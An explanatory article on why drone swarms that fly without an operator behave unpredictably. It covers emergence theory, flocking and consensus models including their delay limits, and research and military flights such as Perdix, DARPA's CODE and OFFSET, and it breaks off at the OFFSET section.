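# Unpredictable group behaviour in drone swarms that operate without external control

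## What a self-coordinating drone swarm is and what "unpredictable" means

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another towards a goal, with no central controller directing each one. Every drone runs its own copy of the control software and follows local rules, which are instructions that use only its own sensor readings and information from neighbouring drones. That information travels over intra-swarm links, which can be radio, light signals or a camera's view of how nearby drones are moving. External control means commands sent from outside the swarm after launch, by a person or a ground station. A swarm can fly with or without external control.

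Jamming, which fills a radio channel with noise, can cut the operator's link mid-mission, so designers who expect jamming build drones that make decisions on board. The German defence company Helsing claims that its HX-2 drone can search for and engage targets without a signal. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) reports this claim but warns against taking manufacturers at their word.

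After the link fails, the swarm's behaviour follows from its rules, the links between its drones and its surroundings. How much of that behaviour a designer, tester or commander can predict depends on which aspect of it they want to predict and on how the drones coordinate.

### Light shows, mass launches and swarms

There is no agreed definition of a swarm, according to *Robotic Swarms* (2020), a research brief from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Its working definition is multi-robot systems in which "robots coordinate their actions to work collectively towards the execution of a goal", which is broad enough to include a group with a central controller. Swarm roboticists usually use a narrower definition. Brambilla and colleagues, whose principles Hälterlein summarises, require that the robots sense and communicate only locally, and that they have no access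 to central control or to knowledge of the whole group. This narrower definition is the useful one for a swarm that has lost its operator.

A drone light show is not a self-coordinating swarm. Its drones follow a stored routine, according to a primer from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Anyone who has the file can say where each drone should be at every second, and if one drops out, the others have no rule for closing the gap. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) check the light show against six conditions and find that it fails two, because the drones do not adjust their actions to what they sense and someone outside directs them. They also report that engineers tend to call the show a swarm, while biologists adamantly refuse to.

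A mass launch of drones that do not communicate is not a self-coordinating swarm. The Lowy Institute puts the so-called swarm attacks on a Russian airbase, a Syrian military convoy and Saudi oil fields in this class, because the drones arrived together but exchanged no information. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) suggests the name "proto-swarm" for such attacks. They can be very destructive, but the group is no harder to understand than its individual drones, because the special difficulty of swarms comes from interaction between drones.

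### Four ways to organise the group

Verbruggen distinguishes four command structures, two with a central planner and two without. Whether a structure still works after the operator's link is lost depends mostly on where the computer that makes the decisions is.

| Structure | How drones get their tasks | What happens when the operator's link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised control | One leader commands every drone | The group loses direction if the leader is on the ground; it carries on if the leader flies with it, for as long as that leader lasts |
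| Hierarchical coordination | Leaders pass tasks down through layers | As above, and the loss of a mid-level leader strands the drones below it |
| Coordination by consensus | Drones vote or hold an auction among themselves | The group carries on while the intra-swarm links hold |
| Emergent coordination | Each drone responds to the drones around it | The group carries on, and may need no radio at all if drones can see one another |

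Many roboticists would not call the groups in the top two rows swarms. Verbruggen includes them because policy debates do. She says centralised groups find good-enough solutions quickly and their behaviour is easier to plan in advance, but they distribute commands slowly and depend on the leader. Decentralised groups need little bandwidth and have no single point of failure, but each drone acts only on local information, and the group as a whole is less predictable. The structures that best withstand jamming are therefore also the hardest to predict, and designers cannot easily avoid this trade-off.

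### Obstacles to human control

Verbruggen's paper is an early policy paper on the problem, and parts of it are out of date. She expected operational military swarms to be a few decades away, but Hälterlein records a reported use in combat as early as May 2021. Verbruggen's list of obstacles to human control is less dated.

She writes that operators can steer a swarm in four ways. They can switch between packages of stored behaviours, change a parameter such as the minimum distance between drones, take remote control of selected members, or place signals in the surroundings that attract or repel the drones. Nearly all of this works indirectly, because instructions act on individual drones, which also respond to each other, rather than on the swarm as a whole. The number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the size of the group. Operators struggle to form an accurate picture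 of the swarm's state, partly because they judge it by its appearance, which is a poor guide to how well it is doing. Bandwidth is also scarce, and signals arrive late.

A swarm takes time to settle after a command, and a second command that arrives too soon can undo the first. Verbruggen notes that when a swarm has partly split up, repeated orders to join together can fragment it further. The literature calls the remedy "neglect benevolence", meaning that the operator does better to wait and send nothing, though few people find this natural under pressure.

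When a swarm has lost its operator, the problems of overload, delay and bad timing disappear because nobody is steering. The four means of steering disappear too, so the only human control left is what people chose before launch. That control depends on predicting and testing what the group will do, which Verbruggen lists as another obstacle. She notes that engineers can check that each drone meets its specification, but that this does not establish how the collective will behave. Most tests take place in simulations or controlled laboratories, without the noise and weather that cause much of the unpredictability. She does not think the problem is insoluble in principle. The US Defense Science Board, which Hälterlein quotes, judged that one could hardly know beforehand whether a collective's adaptive responses would help or harm a mission.

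### Nominal, weak and strong emergence

Group behaviour that nobody programmed into any single drone is usually called "emergence". The philosopher Mark Bedau distinguished three meanings of the term, and his paper *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* gives the version that much of the swarm literature cites.

Nominal emergence, the mildest kind, occurs when a whole has a property that its parts cannot have. For example, a circle has a shape even though none of its points does. This is unsurprising, because anyone who knows that the points all lie at the same distance from a centre can deduce that they form a circle.

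Strong emergence is the other extreme, in which the whole has causal powers that nothing about the parts can explain, even in principle. Bedau finds no evidence that it plays any role in contemporary science. There is no reason to invoke it for drone swarms either, since code, hardware and air account for everything a drone does.

Weak emergence lies between them. Bedau calls a property of the whole weakly emergent if one can derive it from all the facts about the parts, but *only by simulation*. One can calculate a pendulum's position next week from a formula, without working through the swings in between. A weakly emergent system has no such shortcut, so one must step through every local interaction in turn. Bedau allows for degrees of weak emergence. The version that matters for engineering is slightly looser, in that a shortcut exists in principle but people have to simulate in practice.

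Bedau illustrates it with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead and that update together by a fixed rule about their eight neighbours. One starting pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, expands and sends off smaller patterns that glide away. The only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it, and it settles after 1,103 steps. Bedau then changes the rule so that a live cell survives only with exactly three live neighbours, instead of two or three. Now every starting pattern shrinks quickly to a few still or blinking remnants. We therefore know the kind of outcome in advance, but we still have to step through the run to find out which remnants are left and where.

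Weak emergence does not by itself make a drone swarm's behaviour unforeseeable, since a designer can run a simulation before the flight. But the simulation needs the facts about the parts as input, and in Bedau's definition these include every chance event and everything that enters the system from outside. For a swarm outdoors, that means each gust and each sensor error, which nobody knows in advance. Knowledge of what kind of outcome to expect comes from watching many runs. Bedau describes such regularities as empirical, like the knowledge that a rock can break a window, so they are reliable only for the range of conditions in which someone has observed the system.

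### Is emergence in the swarm or in the observer?

Vega and Nowzari think that definitions like these leave out the observer. In their main example, six evenly spaced dots move round a circle at constant speed, and an observer has a complete record of where every dot went. The question is whether this is emergence.

Vega and Nowzari describe four mechanisms that could produce that same record. First, the dots may be parts of one rigid turning object, like ducks on a merry-go-round, in which case there is only one thing and nothing emerges. Second, they may be separate objects that outside forces push along without any interaction, which Vega and Nowzari class as nominal emergence. Third, they may be simple robots with a one-bit sensor that turn one way when another robot is in view and the other way when none is, and circle together as a result. This is weak emergence, and the only one of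 the four that passes Vega and Nowzari's checklist for a swarm. Fourth, they may be robots running a controller that someone designed to keep them circling a target at even spacing. This is also weak emergence, but Vega and Nowzari don't count it as a swarm because the robots' instructions already contain the shape. An observer cannot tell from the record of movement which mechanism produced it. Vega and Nowzari conclude that the type of emergence depends entirely on the observer's perception and knowledge.

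The example is a good one, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. It establishes that an observer cannot read the mechanism off the movement. It does not follow that there is no fact about the mechanism, and their own formal definitions suggest that there is one: emergence is nominal if a robot's motion does not depend on the states of the others, and weak if it does. That is a property of the robots, whoever is watching. (It is also not Bedau's distinction. Two drones that hold a fixed distance interact, yet a simple formula may describe them completely.)

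Bedau had already answered a version of the objection. On his account, weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, not on which ones people have found. Someone who discovered a shortcut would therefore change our beliefs about what is emergent without changing the facts. *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (Bedau, 2008) defends the same position at length and locates weak emergence in the causal structure of the world.

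Other researchers have tried to measure emergence from data. *Reconciling emergences* (2020) proposes a quantity that compares how well a feature of the group predicts its own future with how well the individual members predict it:

$$\Psi = I(V_t; V_{t'}) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_t^i; V_{t'})$$

Here $V_t$ is the group feature at time $t$ (for instance, the flock's centre of mass), $X_t^i$ is the state of member $i$, and $t'$ is a later time. $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $\Psi$ is above zero, the group feature carries information about its own future that the members, taken one by one, do not.

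The test case was a simulated flock of ten. When members had little tendency to avoid each other, they orbited a stable centre and $\Psi$ was not positive, because each member alone was already a good predictor of where the centre would be. When avoidance was strong, the flock dispersed and the centre no longer predicted much. The measure detected emergence only between these extremes. A negative value, however, is inconclusive. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) explains why this problem gets worse as groups grow. Information that all $n$ members share enters the sum $n$ times, so the formula subtracts it $n-1$ times too often. In a swarm of 100 drones that is 99 times too often, which is enough to hide real emergence. The paper adds the shared information back step by step and reports that the corrected measure detects emergence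 in both simulated and real flocking data.

This measure improves on arguing about surprise, but someone still has to choose the group feature, and Sas and colleagues also have to choose among several definitions of shared information. They caution that such measures capture statistical dependence, not causal mechanism, a difference the six dots illustrate. People who talk about "unpredictable emergent behaviour" tend to miss that a positive $\Psi$ requires the group feature to predict its own future to some extent. Emergence in this sense can therefore make the group easier to forecast than its members.

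The practical part of Vega and Nowzari's argument still holds. Whether a swarm is unpredictable depends on who is trying to predict it. The designer has the code and the simulation records, the commander may have a briefing, and an adversary can only watch the drones. This is why Verbruggen worries that opponents will misread a harmless swarm as an attack.

### Three questions

Someone who calls a swarm unpredictable also has to say what can't be predicted. They may mean that nobody can tell where each drone will go, which group pattern will form (whether the drones spread out, circle, bunch up or split), or what harm the group can do. A swarm can be unpredictable in one of these ways but predictable in another.

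Suppose twelve small unarmed drones search a bare salt flat for a radio beacon, each reacting to its neighbours and to the wind. Nobody can predict which drone will be over which spot in the fourth minute, and a second flight from the same start would go differently. The overall pattern is easier to predict. After enough test flights, the designers may find that the drones nearly always spread out and occasionally bunch. The organisers can work out the worst possible harm without predicting the swarm's behaviour. If the batteries last five minutes and no drone can exceed 10 metres per second over the ground in that day's wind, none can get further than 3 kilometres from the launch point, whatever its rules are and whatever its neighbours do. If the organisers keep people and aircraft out of that circle, the worst result is twelve broken drones.

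According to UNIDIR, such limits confine where and how long a swarm can operate but may not directly set its behaviour. They can still influence behaviour indirectly. For example, drones that turn back at a boundary may crowd along it.

People alarmed about swarms often switch from one of these questions to another without acknowledging it. Hälterlein, for example, reports the argument that because swarms are unpredictable, humans risk losing control over decisions to attack. That inference fails for the drones on the salt flat, because there is no attack to decide on and the circle is empty. The argument is stronger for an armed swarm over a town. Range and payload still limit the harm there, but the limit is too high to be reassuring, so a commander would need to know a good deal about which pattern will form, and perhaps about where individual drones will go.

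## How local rules produce group behaviour

Designers find out which pattern a swarm will form by writing its local rules as a mathematical model, then simulating the model or, if the rules are simple enough, solving it. Many of these models predate drone swarms and come from computer animation, physics and biology.

### Reynolds's flocking rules

Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, described a way for animators to produce a flock of birds on screen without scripting each bird's path. He gave every simulated bird, or "boid", the same three rules, in order of priority:

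1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Match the speed and heading of nearby flockmates.
3. Stay close to nearby flockmates.

Each rule produces a request to accelerate in some direction, and the program must combine these requests. Reynolds first took a weighted average. This worked well enough in open space, but near an obstacle two requests could point in opposite directions and cancel, so that the boid flew almost straight ahead. He then limited each boid's total acceleration, and the program allocated it to the rules in order of priority until none was left. Two flocks with the same three rules can therefore behave differently in an emergency if their programs combine the requests differently.

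Limiting each boid's responses to its neighbours matters as much as the rules themselves. In an earlier version, each boid steered towards the centre of the entire flock, so a scattered flock converged on one point all at once. Once the boids responded only to their neighbours, they moved like a real flock and could also split to pass an obstacle. They need no separate rule for splitting, because a boid that stays close to its neighbours will follow them round the left side of a tree even if the rest of the flock goes right. Animators want this effect, but in a drone swarm it can lead to fragmentation, in which subgroups no longer exchange information.

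Reynolds's model has no chance events once it is running. He set the starting positions and headings at random, but replaying the same random numbers would produce exactly the same flight. Even so, he could not tell from the rules and starting positions how a run would go, and the flock sometimes did not move as he intended. His flocks are weakly emergent in the same way as the Game of Life.

He also noticed that a flock on its own tends to settle into a steady state, and that obstacles cause most of the interesting motion. A swarm is therefore likely to look more predictable in a test flight over an empty field than it will be in a town.

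### The Vicsek model

Reynolds judged his flocks mostly by eye. In 1995 Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues reduced flocking to a single rule, added noise and measured the result (*Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*).

Their particles all move at the same constant speed in a square. Opposite edges of the square join up, so a particle that leaves on the right comes back on the left. At each time step, every particle takes the average heading of all the particles within a fixed radius $r$, itself included, and adds a random error:

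$$\theta_i(t+1) = \langle \theta(t) \rangle_r + \Delta\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the heading of particle $i$, the angle brackets stand for the average over its neighbourhood, and $\Delta\theta_i$ is a random angle between $-\eta/2$ and $+\eta/2$, where $\eta$ is the amount of noise. The program averages the sines and cosines of the headings instead of the angles, because the plain average of 359° and 1° is 180°, even though both headings are close to 0°. Each particle then moves one step forward along its heading.

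To measure alignment, Vicsek and colleagues add up the velocities of all $N$ particles as arrows and divide the length of the resulting arrow by $N$ times the common speed $v$:

$$v_a = \frac{1}{Nv}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{v}_i\right|$$

If all the particles move in the same direction, $v_a$ is 1. If they move in random directions, their velocities nearly cancel and $v_a$ is close to 0.

In three runs with 300 particles, every particle followed the same rule, and only the noise and the density differed between runs. In a square 25 radii wide with little noise ($\eta = 0.1$), the particles formed separate groups, each travelling in its own direction. In a square 7 radii wide with much more noise ($\eta = 2.0$), they moved almost at random. In a square 5 radii wide with little noise, they all travelled in the same direction.

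When Vicsek and colleagues lowered the noise at a fixed density, alignment appeared below a critical value $\eta_c$ and grew roughly as $(\eta_c - \eta)^{0.45}$. Physicists call such a change a phase transition, by analogy with freezing or magnetisation. Because the exponent is less than 1, the curve is steepest at the threshold. If the noise rises from 10% below the critical value to 1% below it, alignment falls by almost two thirds.

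The threshold can be high. For one density, Vicsek and colleagues estimated that a very large group would keep some common direction until $\eta$ reached about 2.9 radians, where each particle can deviate from the average heading by up to 83 degrees on either side. Averaging over neighbours removes much of the individual error, so a designer can know more about the group than about any of its members.

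Order also disappears when density falls, as *Mechanism of the Nonequilibrium Phase Transition in Self-Propelled Particles with Alignment* (2024) restates. In a drone swarm, gusts and poor position readings add noise, and density falls when the swarm spreads out or loses members. The noise level at which order disappears depends on the system's size as well as its density, according to *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009), so a designer cannot measure it once and reuse the value.

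That paper reviews a long argument about whether the transition is gradual or abrupt. Vicsek and colleagues thought it was gradual, and the review presents simulations of up to 131,044 particles in which it still looks gradual. *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018) reports a later view that the transition resembles the one between a gas and a liquid. If so, a group can stay in its old state for some time after conditions cross the threshold, and order may return at a different noise level from the one at which it broke down.

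Whether a swarm loses order gradually or abruptly as noise increases matters to anyone who has to monitor it. If order fades gradually, onboard software could detect falling alignment and respond in time. If the change is abrupt, there may be no such warning, and returning the noise to its old level may not restore order.

### One set of rules, several patterns

Particles in the Vicsek model are confined to a square. In open space they would drift apart at any level of noise, because nothing attracts them to one another. *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups* (Couzin, Krause and colleagues, 2002) raised this objection and presented a model whose groups stay together on their own.

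One model simulates between 10 and 100 animals in three dimensions. Three concentric zones surround each animal. If any neighbours are in the innermost zone, the animal turns away from them and ignores the rest. Otherwise it aligns with neighbours in the middle zone and heads towards those in the outer zone, averaging the two directions if both zones contain neighbours. Each animal has a blind region behind it, a limited turning rate, and a small random error in its heading.

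Couzin and colleagues then varied the widths of the alignment and attraction zones. For each setting, they measured the group's alignment, much as Vicsek and colleagues had, and its rotation about its centre. They found four patterns.

| Pattern | Alignment | Rotation | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose cluster | Low | Low | Little or no alignment zone |
| Rotating ring | Low | High | Narrow alignment zone, wide attraction zone |
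| Travelling group whose members change places | High | Low | Medium alignment zone, medium or wide attraction zone |
| Travelling group with nearly fixed places | Very high | Low | Wide alignment zone |

The boundaries between these patterns are sharp, so a small change in the width of a zone can turn a ring into a travelling group. *The evolution of distributed sensing and collective computation in animal populations* cites experiments on real animals in which minor changes in individual behaviour, such as speed, also set off sudden changes in the whole group. In the Vicsek model, however, speed made no difference over a hundredfold range. A designer therefore cannot assume that two models have the same important parameters.

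Couzin and colleagues began all these runs with the animals pointing in random directions. In a second experiment, they widened the alignment zone in small steps while the group was moving. They kept the outer edge of the attraction zone fixed and ran 2,000 time steps (200 seconds of simulated time) at each setting. The group began as a loose cluster, became a ring when the radius of the alignment zone approached 1.5 units, and changed into a travelling group beyond about 2.5 units. When they narrowed the zone again, no ring formed. The group kept travelling until the radius fell below 1.5 units, then collapsed back into a cluster.

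Between 1.5 and 2.5 units, animals with identical rules and settings formed a ring if the group had previously been a cluster, and a travelling group if it had previously been travelling. No animal in the model stores any record of the past, but the group's earlier arrangement affects what happens next, because an animal whose neighbours already point the same way aligns with them and helps to keep the pattern going. Couzin (2009) later described it as a general principle of such models that the same individual interactions can support several stable patterns.

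If a drone swarm's pattern depends on what happened to the swarm earlier, testers cannot predict the pattern from a complete record of its software and settings. A swarm that has just squeezed past an obstacle may settle into a different pattern from one that has just taken off. A test programme would have to vary what happens before each measurement as well as the settings.

The table also leaves out groups that broke up, because Couzin and colleagues analysed only those that stayed together. When both zones were narrow, more than half of the groups broke up. Narrowing the field of view had a similar effect, and once each animal could see only about 230 of the 360 degrees around it, break-ups were common whatever the widths of the zones. Drones that follow one another by camera may well have a narrower view than that, so the first question for them is whether the swarm will stay together,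 and only then which pattern it will form.

### How delay can undo agreement

The models so far assume that neighbours' positions and headings are available almost at once. In a real swarm, information takes time to measure, send and process. The effect of delay is easiest to see in consensus, the process by which drones reach one shared value by exchanging values with neighbours. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, review the theory. In the simplest rule, each drone keeps changing its own value $x_i$ at a rate equal to the sum of its differences from its neighbours, a set written $N_i$:

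$$\dot{x}_i(t) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \bigl(x_j(t) - x_i(t)\bigr)$$

Suppose three drones at heights of 90, 100 and 116 metres use the rule to agree on a height. If every link works in both directions and a chain of links connects every pair of drones, they will converge on the average of their starting heights, 102 metres. No drone needs a count of the others. If failed links split the group into separate parts, the parts will generally settle on different heights.

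The pattern of links determines how the group converges, and engineers summarise it in a table of numbers called the Laplacian matrix. Each drone has one row. The drone's number of neighbours goes in its own column, −1 goes in the column of each neighbour, and 0 goes everywhere else. For three drones in a line, where only the middle one communicates with both of the others, the matrix is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

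and the rule for the whole group becomes $\dot{x} = -Lx$.

Certain patterns of disagreement keep their shape under this rule as they shrink. In the pattern $(1, 0, -1)$, one end drone is a metre too high and the other a metre too low. Applying $L$ multiplies this pattern by 1, so it shrinks at a rate of 1 per second. Applying $L$ to $(1, -2, 1)$, where the middle drone is too low and both end drones are too high, multiplies it by 3, so it shrinks three times as fast. These multipliers are the eigenvalues of the matrix. Full agreement, $(1, 1, 1)$, has the eigenvalue 0 because nothing changes. Any other disagreement is a mixture of the three patterns, so the smallest eigenvalue above zero determines how long agreement takes.

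The largest eigenvalue sets how much delay the group can stand. Suppose that all the values in the rule are $\tau$ seconds old. A pattern of disagreement $y$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ then follows

$$\dot{y}(t) = -\lambda\, y(t-\tau)$$

The drones are now correcting a disagreement that existed $\tau$ seconds ago. They carry on correcting after they have reached agreement, overshoot, and then have to come back. If $\lambda\tau$ is small, each overshoot is smaller than the last. When $\lambda\tau$ reaches $\pi/2$, the correction lags by exactly a quarter of a cycle and the swings never die down. Above that value they grow. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue reaches this point first, so the group as a whole agrees only if

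$$\tau < \frac{\pi}{2\lambda_{\max}}$$

Olfati-Saber and Murray analysed the delayed rule in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004).

When every drone communicates with every other, the largest eigenvalue equals the number of drones. The delay limit is then about 0.157 seconds for 10 drones and 0.052 seconds for 30. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, 10 drones settle after a few shrinking swings. A group of 15 also settles, but with 16 the limit falls to 0.098 seconds and the group no longer settles. With 30 drones, the disagreement would swing about three times a second and double roughly every 0.15 seconds, until the drones reached the limits of their motors. This can happen without a faulty drone or any change to the code, because each drone adds up 29 differences instead of 9 and so responds more strongly to information that is just as old.

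The calculation depends on several assumptions. The links work in both directions and do not change during the flight. Every link has the same constant delay, and each drone compares its neighbours' old values with an equally old value of its own. A difference of one unit produces a correction of one unit per second ("unit gain"). There is no noise, and each drone can change its value at the required rate immediately, which a real drone cannot do because it has mass. Bliman and Ferrari-Trecate relax the assumption about delay in *Average consensus problems in networks of agents with delayed communications*, giving conditions for agreement when delays vary over time or differ between links.

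The result applies to a particular design, which engineers can avoid in at least two ways. One is to limit the number of neighbours each drone listens to. Olfati-Saber and colleagues note that the largest eigenvalue is at most twice the highest number of neighbours that any drone has. If no drone listens to more than six others, the group can therefore tolerate a delay of at least 0.13 seconds, whatever its size. In one of their examples, 20 nodes in a ring each communicate with their four nearest neighbours. The largest eigenvalue is 6.24, which allows a delay of 0.25 seconds, against 0.08 seconds if all 20 communicated with one another. However, agreement takes about 40 times as long, because the smallest non-zero eigenvalue falls from 20 to 0.48. A few random long-distance links recover much of that speed. For a network of 1,000 nodes with ten neighbours each, Olfati-Saber and colleagues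 report that rewiring can raise the smallest non-zero eigenvalue more than 1,500-fold.

In the second remedy, each drone divides the sum by its number of neighbours, so that it responds to the average difference. When every drone communicates with every other, the delay limit is then about 1.4 seconds for 10 drones and 1.5 seconds for 30, so a larger group is no more sensitive to delay than a small one. This remedy also makes the drones slower to agree. A designer who has tested only 10 drones, with a delay well below the limit, would see no reason to make either change.

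### From equations to flying drones

Outdoor swarms have to cope with delay, noise, wind and limited acceleration, and no simple formula covers the combination. *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi and colleagues, 2018) describes an outdoor flight of 30 drones with no central controller. Including delays, disturbances and the drones' limited ability to manoeuvre in the flocking model gave it too many parameters to tune comfortably by hand, so the researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many settings in simulation and repeatedly varies the ones that score best. The real drones flocked while avoiding obstacles and one another. The flight was the largest of its kind reported at the time.

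Tuning of this sort finds settings that work across the simulated conditions but, unlike the delay formula, does not establish exactly where they stop working. Confidence in the real flight then depends on how closely the simulation matches conditions in the field, and any mismatch is part of the reality gap.

More recent work tries to steer the pattern directly. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, start from the fact that a useful mission usually needs several patterns in sequence. A group may have to hold a formation in the open, squeeze into a line to pass through a corridor and then spread out again. With hand-written rules, engineers often have to design each stage separately. Jin and colleagues instead describe the swarm as a density, like the concentration of a dye in water, with a separate density $\rho_\sigma$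 for the robots in each stage $\sigma$ of the task:

$$\frac{\partial \rho_\sigma}{\partial t} = -\nabla \cdot (u_\sigma \rho_\sigma) + \nabla \cdot (D_\sigma \nabla \rho_\sigma) + R_\sigma(\rho)$$

The first term on the right describes robots moving at velocity $u_\sigma$, towards a target or away from a wall. The second describes robots spreading from crowded places to empty ones, at a rate that depends on $D_\sigma$. The third describes robots switching from one stage to another, for instance from searching to returning, without changing their total number.

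A robot cannot execute a density, so Jin and colleagues work out the velocity each one needs for the group to follow the equation:

$$v_\sigma = u_\sigma - \frac{D_\sigma}{\rho_\sigma}\nabla \rho_\sigma$$

Each robot moves with the flow and away from crowding. A neural network adjusts the strength of these effects, and the rate of switching between stages, based on what the robot senses locally and a memory of earlier observations. The network can only adjust these settings within fixed bounds and does not drive the motors directly. Training rewards it for completing the task and penalises it for departing from the equations.

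Jin and colleagues tested the method on foraging, changing formation, and search and rescue. They ran simulations with different group sizes, disturbances and robot failures, then checked the main patterns on real E-pucks, which are small wheeled robots.

With this approach, designers can read off how strongly the controller is spreading the group or moving it towards a goal. However, the approach matches the density equation exactly only in the limit of very many robots. Density is poorly defined for a group of a dozen, and each robot has to estimate it from what it can sense. The tests also do not show how well the method would work in the air, because they used wheeled robots on a floor, which can stop and do not have to deal with wind.

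### Thresholds, averages and individual paths

Byrnes and Olson, two US Air Force officers, are more pessimistic about prediction. In *Forged at the Edge of Chaos* (2022), they propose the term "emergent function weapons" for weapons whose function appears only when many devices interact. They write that such functions become apparent only when the system runs, and they expect designers to search large numbers of simulations for the rare combinations of parameters that work.

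The models of Reynolds and of Couzin and colleagues fit that description well. The consensus rule does not, because it has what Bedau would call a shortcut: anyone who knows the links and the delay can calculate, without a simulation, whether the group will settle. Designers therefore have some choice over how far they can foresee a swarm's behaviour, and a simple rule with a known stability limit may be more useful to them than a more sophisticated one that they can only simulate.

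Where simulation is the only option, designers learn about averages, which can be misleading. Couzin and colleagues averaged 30 runs for each setting in their map of patterns. If half of a swarm's test flights ended in a ring, with alignment near 0, and half in a travelling group, with alignment near 1, the average alignment would be about 0.5, which describes none of the flights. The share of flights that ended in each pattern would be more informative. Averages are also least reliable close to a threshold, where Vicsek and colleagues' largest simulations showed large fluctuations and took a long time to settle.

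A commander who correctly forecasts the pattern may still not know where the swarm is going. In the Vicsek model, an aligned group settles on its direction by chance, and a ring in Couzin and colleagues' model is as likely to turn one way as the other. Reynolds needed his flocks to arrive on cue, so he added a rule that steered every boid towards a common target. A designer can likewise give the drones a common target before launch, which makes the group's general course much easier to predict.

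The paths of individual drones are the hardest thing to forecast, but their positions within the group are less random. When Couzin and colleagues gave their animals slightly different abilities, the faster ones tended to end up near the front of a travelling group and those that made larger movement errors at the back. A designer who knows that one drone has a stronger motor than the others can reasonably expect it to be near the front.

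## What research and military swarms have done in flight

Accounts of swarm flights nearly always give the number of drones but seldom describe failures in much detail. Five questions help compare the flights: how many drones flew, who or what coordinated them, which links they used, what a human decided and what failed. Coordination and human decisions matter more here than the number of drones, because a flight steered throughout by a person or a ground computer is weak evidence about what a swarm does on its own.

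### The first large flights

On 27 August 2015 a laboratory at the Naval Postgraduate School in California flew 50 small aircraft at once. They flew in two groups of 25 and exchanged information over wireless links, according to the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015). Two operators managed their behaviour and condition. The cooperation was basic, with followers flying after a leader, so a group's path could be roughly predicted from its leader's. Apart from logistics, the main difficulty in such large experiments is communicating and keeping consensus, according to *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020). The school later matched ten foam gliders against ten that ran software from the Georgia Tech Research Institute. Defense Daily reports that each side tried to get behind the other and that an "arbitrator"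 ruled on the mock kills.

In October 2016, three US Navy fighters released 103 very small drones called Perdix over China Lake, California. The Department of Defense said the drones had shown collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing", meaning the group adjusts when drones join or leave. William Roper, who directed the office behind the test, said that the swarm had no leader and that every Perdix communicated with every other.

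Ball (2017), in *US DoD Releases Micro-Drone Swarm from Fighter Jets*, adds that the swarm has no exact plan for performing its task before release. The designers probably wanted this. If the drones divide up the work in the air, nobody can say beforehand which drone will do which part, even when the group behaves exactly as intended.

Under the simplest consensus rule, a group of 103 drones, each responding to all the others, would tolerate a delay of only about 0.015 seconds. Perdix presumably used a different rule, but the announcement does not describe it, and it reports no failures.

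Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, doubts that Perdix was a fully fledged swarm, and has the same doubt about a Chinese flight in which an academic and corporate partnership reportedly flew 67 drones in 2016. She describes the swarms of the time as pre-programmed or remotely controlled, whereas Roper specifically denied that Perdix was pre-programmed. The dispute is hard to settle from a press release, and film of the drones would not settle it either, as with the six circling dots.

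A later Chinese project published more detail about its engineering. *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* (2019), from the National University of Defense Technology, describes field experiments in which 21 fixed-wing drones flew in formation and recognised and tracked targets. The drones shared control through a distributed architecture, but the researchers still chose well-defined missions in advance.

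### Flying on after the link fails

In most of these flights an operator could still reach the drones. The US defence research agency DARPA set out to test what drones do when no operator can reach them, in its CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) programme. Previously, a drone that lost contact with its operator returned to its last programmed mission. CODE was supposed to let a group of drones share information and change its plan while out of contact.

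DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of drone tests at Yuma, Arizona. After a human commander gave the group its objectives, testers cut off satellite navigation and communications with the commander for extended periods. The drones kept searching for targets and dividing them among themselves, including targets that appeared during the mission. DARPA (2019) reports that the aircraft completed their objectives in four runs against simulated threats at the final demonstration in February 2019.

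These tests come closest to a swarm operating without external control, but no more than six of the aircraft were real. The others, up to 24 in the first series and 14 in the second, were simulated, as were the threats. Simulated aircraft can make the planning problem harder, but they are exposed only to the wind and radio problems programmed into the simulation. DARPA says that the group pursued its objectives after the links failed. It does not say how much the group's decisions varied from run to run, which a commander would need to know to predict them.

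In 2022 researchers at Zhejiang University in China flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest without satellite positioning. Each drone used its own camera and computer to find a way between the stems, and broadcast its planned path so that the others could avoid it. The forest was harder to fly through than an open test range, but the mission was simple. The drones only had to get through without hitting anything, so the researchers knew the group's general course, even though each drone's exact route depended on the stems and on its neighbours.

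### Congestion in a mock town

The most detailed evidence of unwanted group behaviour comes from another DARPA programme, OFFSET, which aimed to deploy up to 250 air and ground vehicles in urban areas. Two teams took part in its final exercise in November 2021, in a training town about 300 metres across at Fort Campbell, and both have published engineering papers on it.

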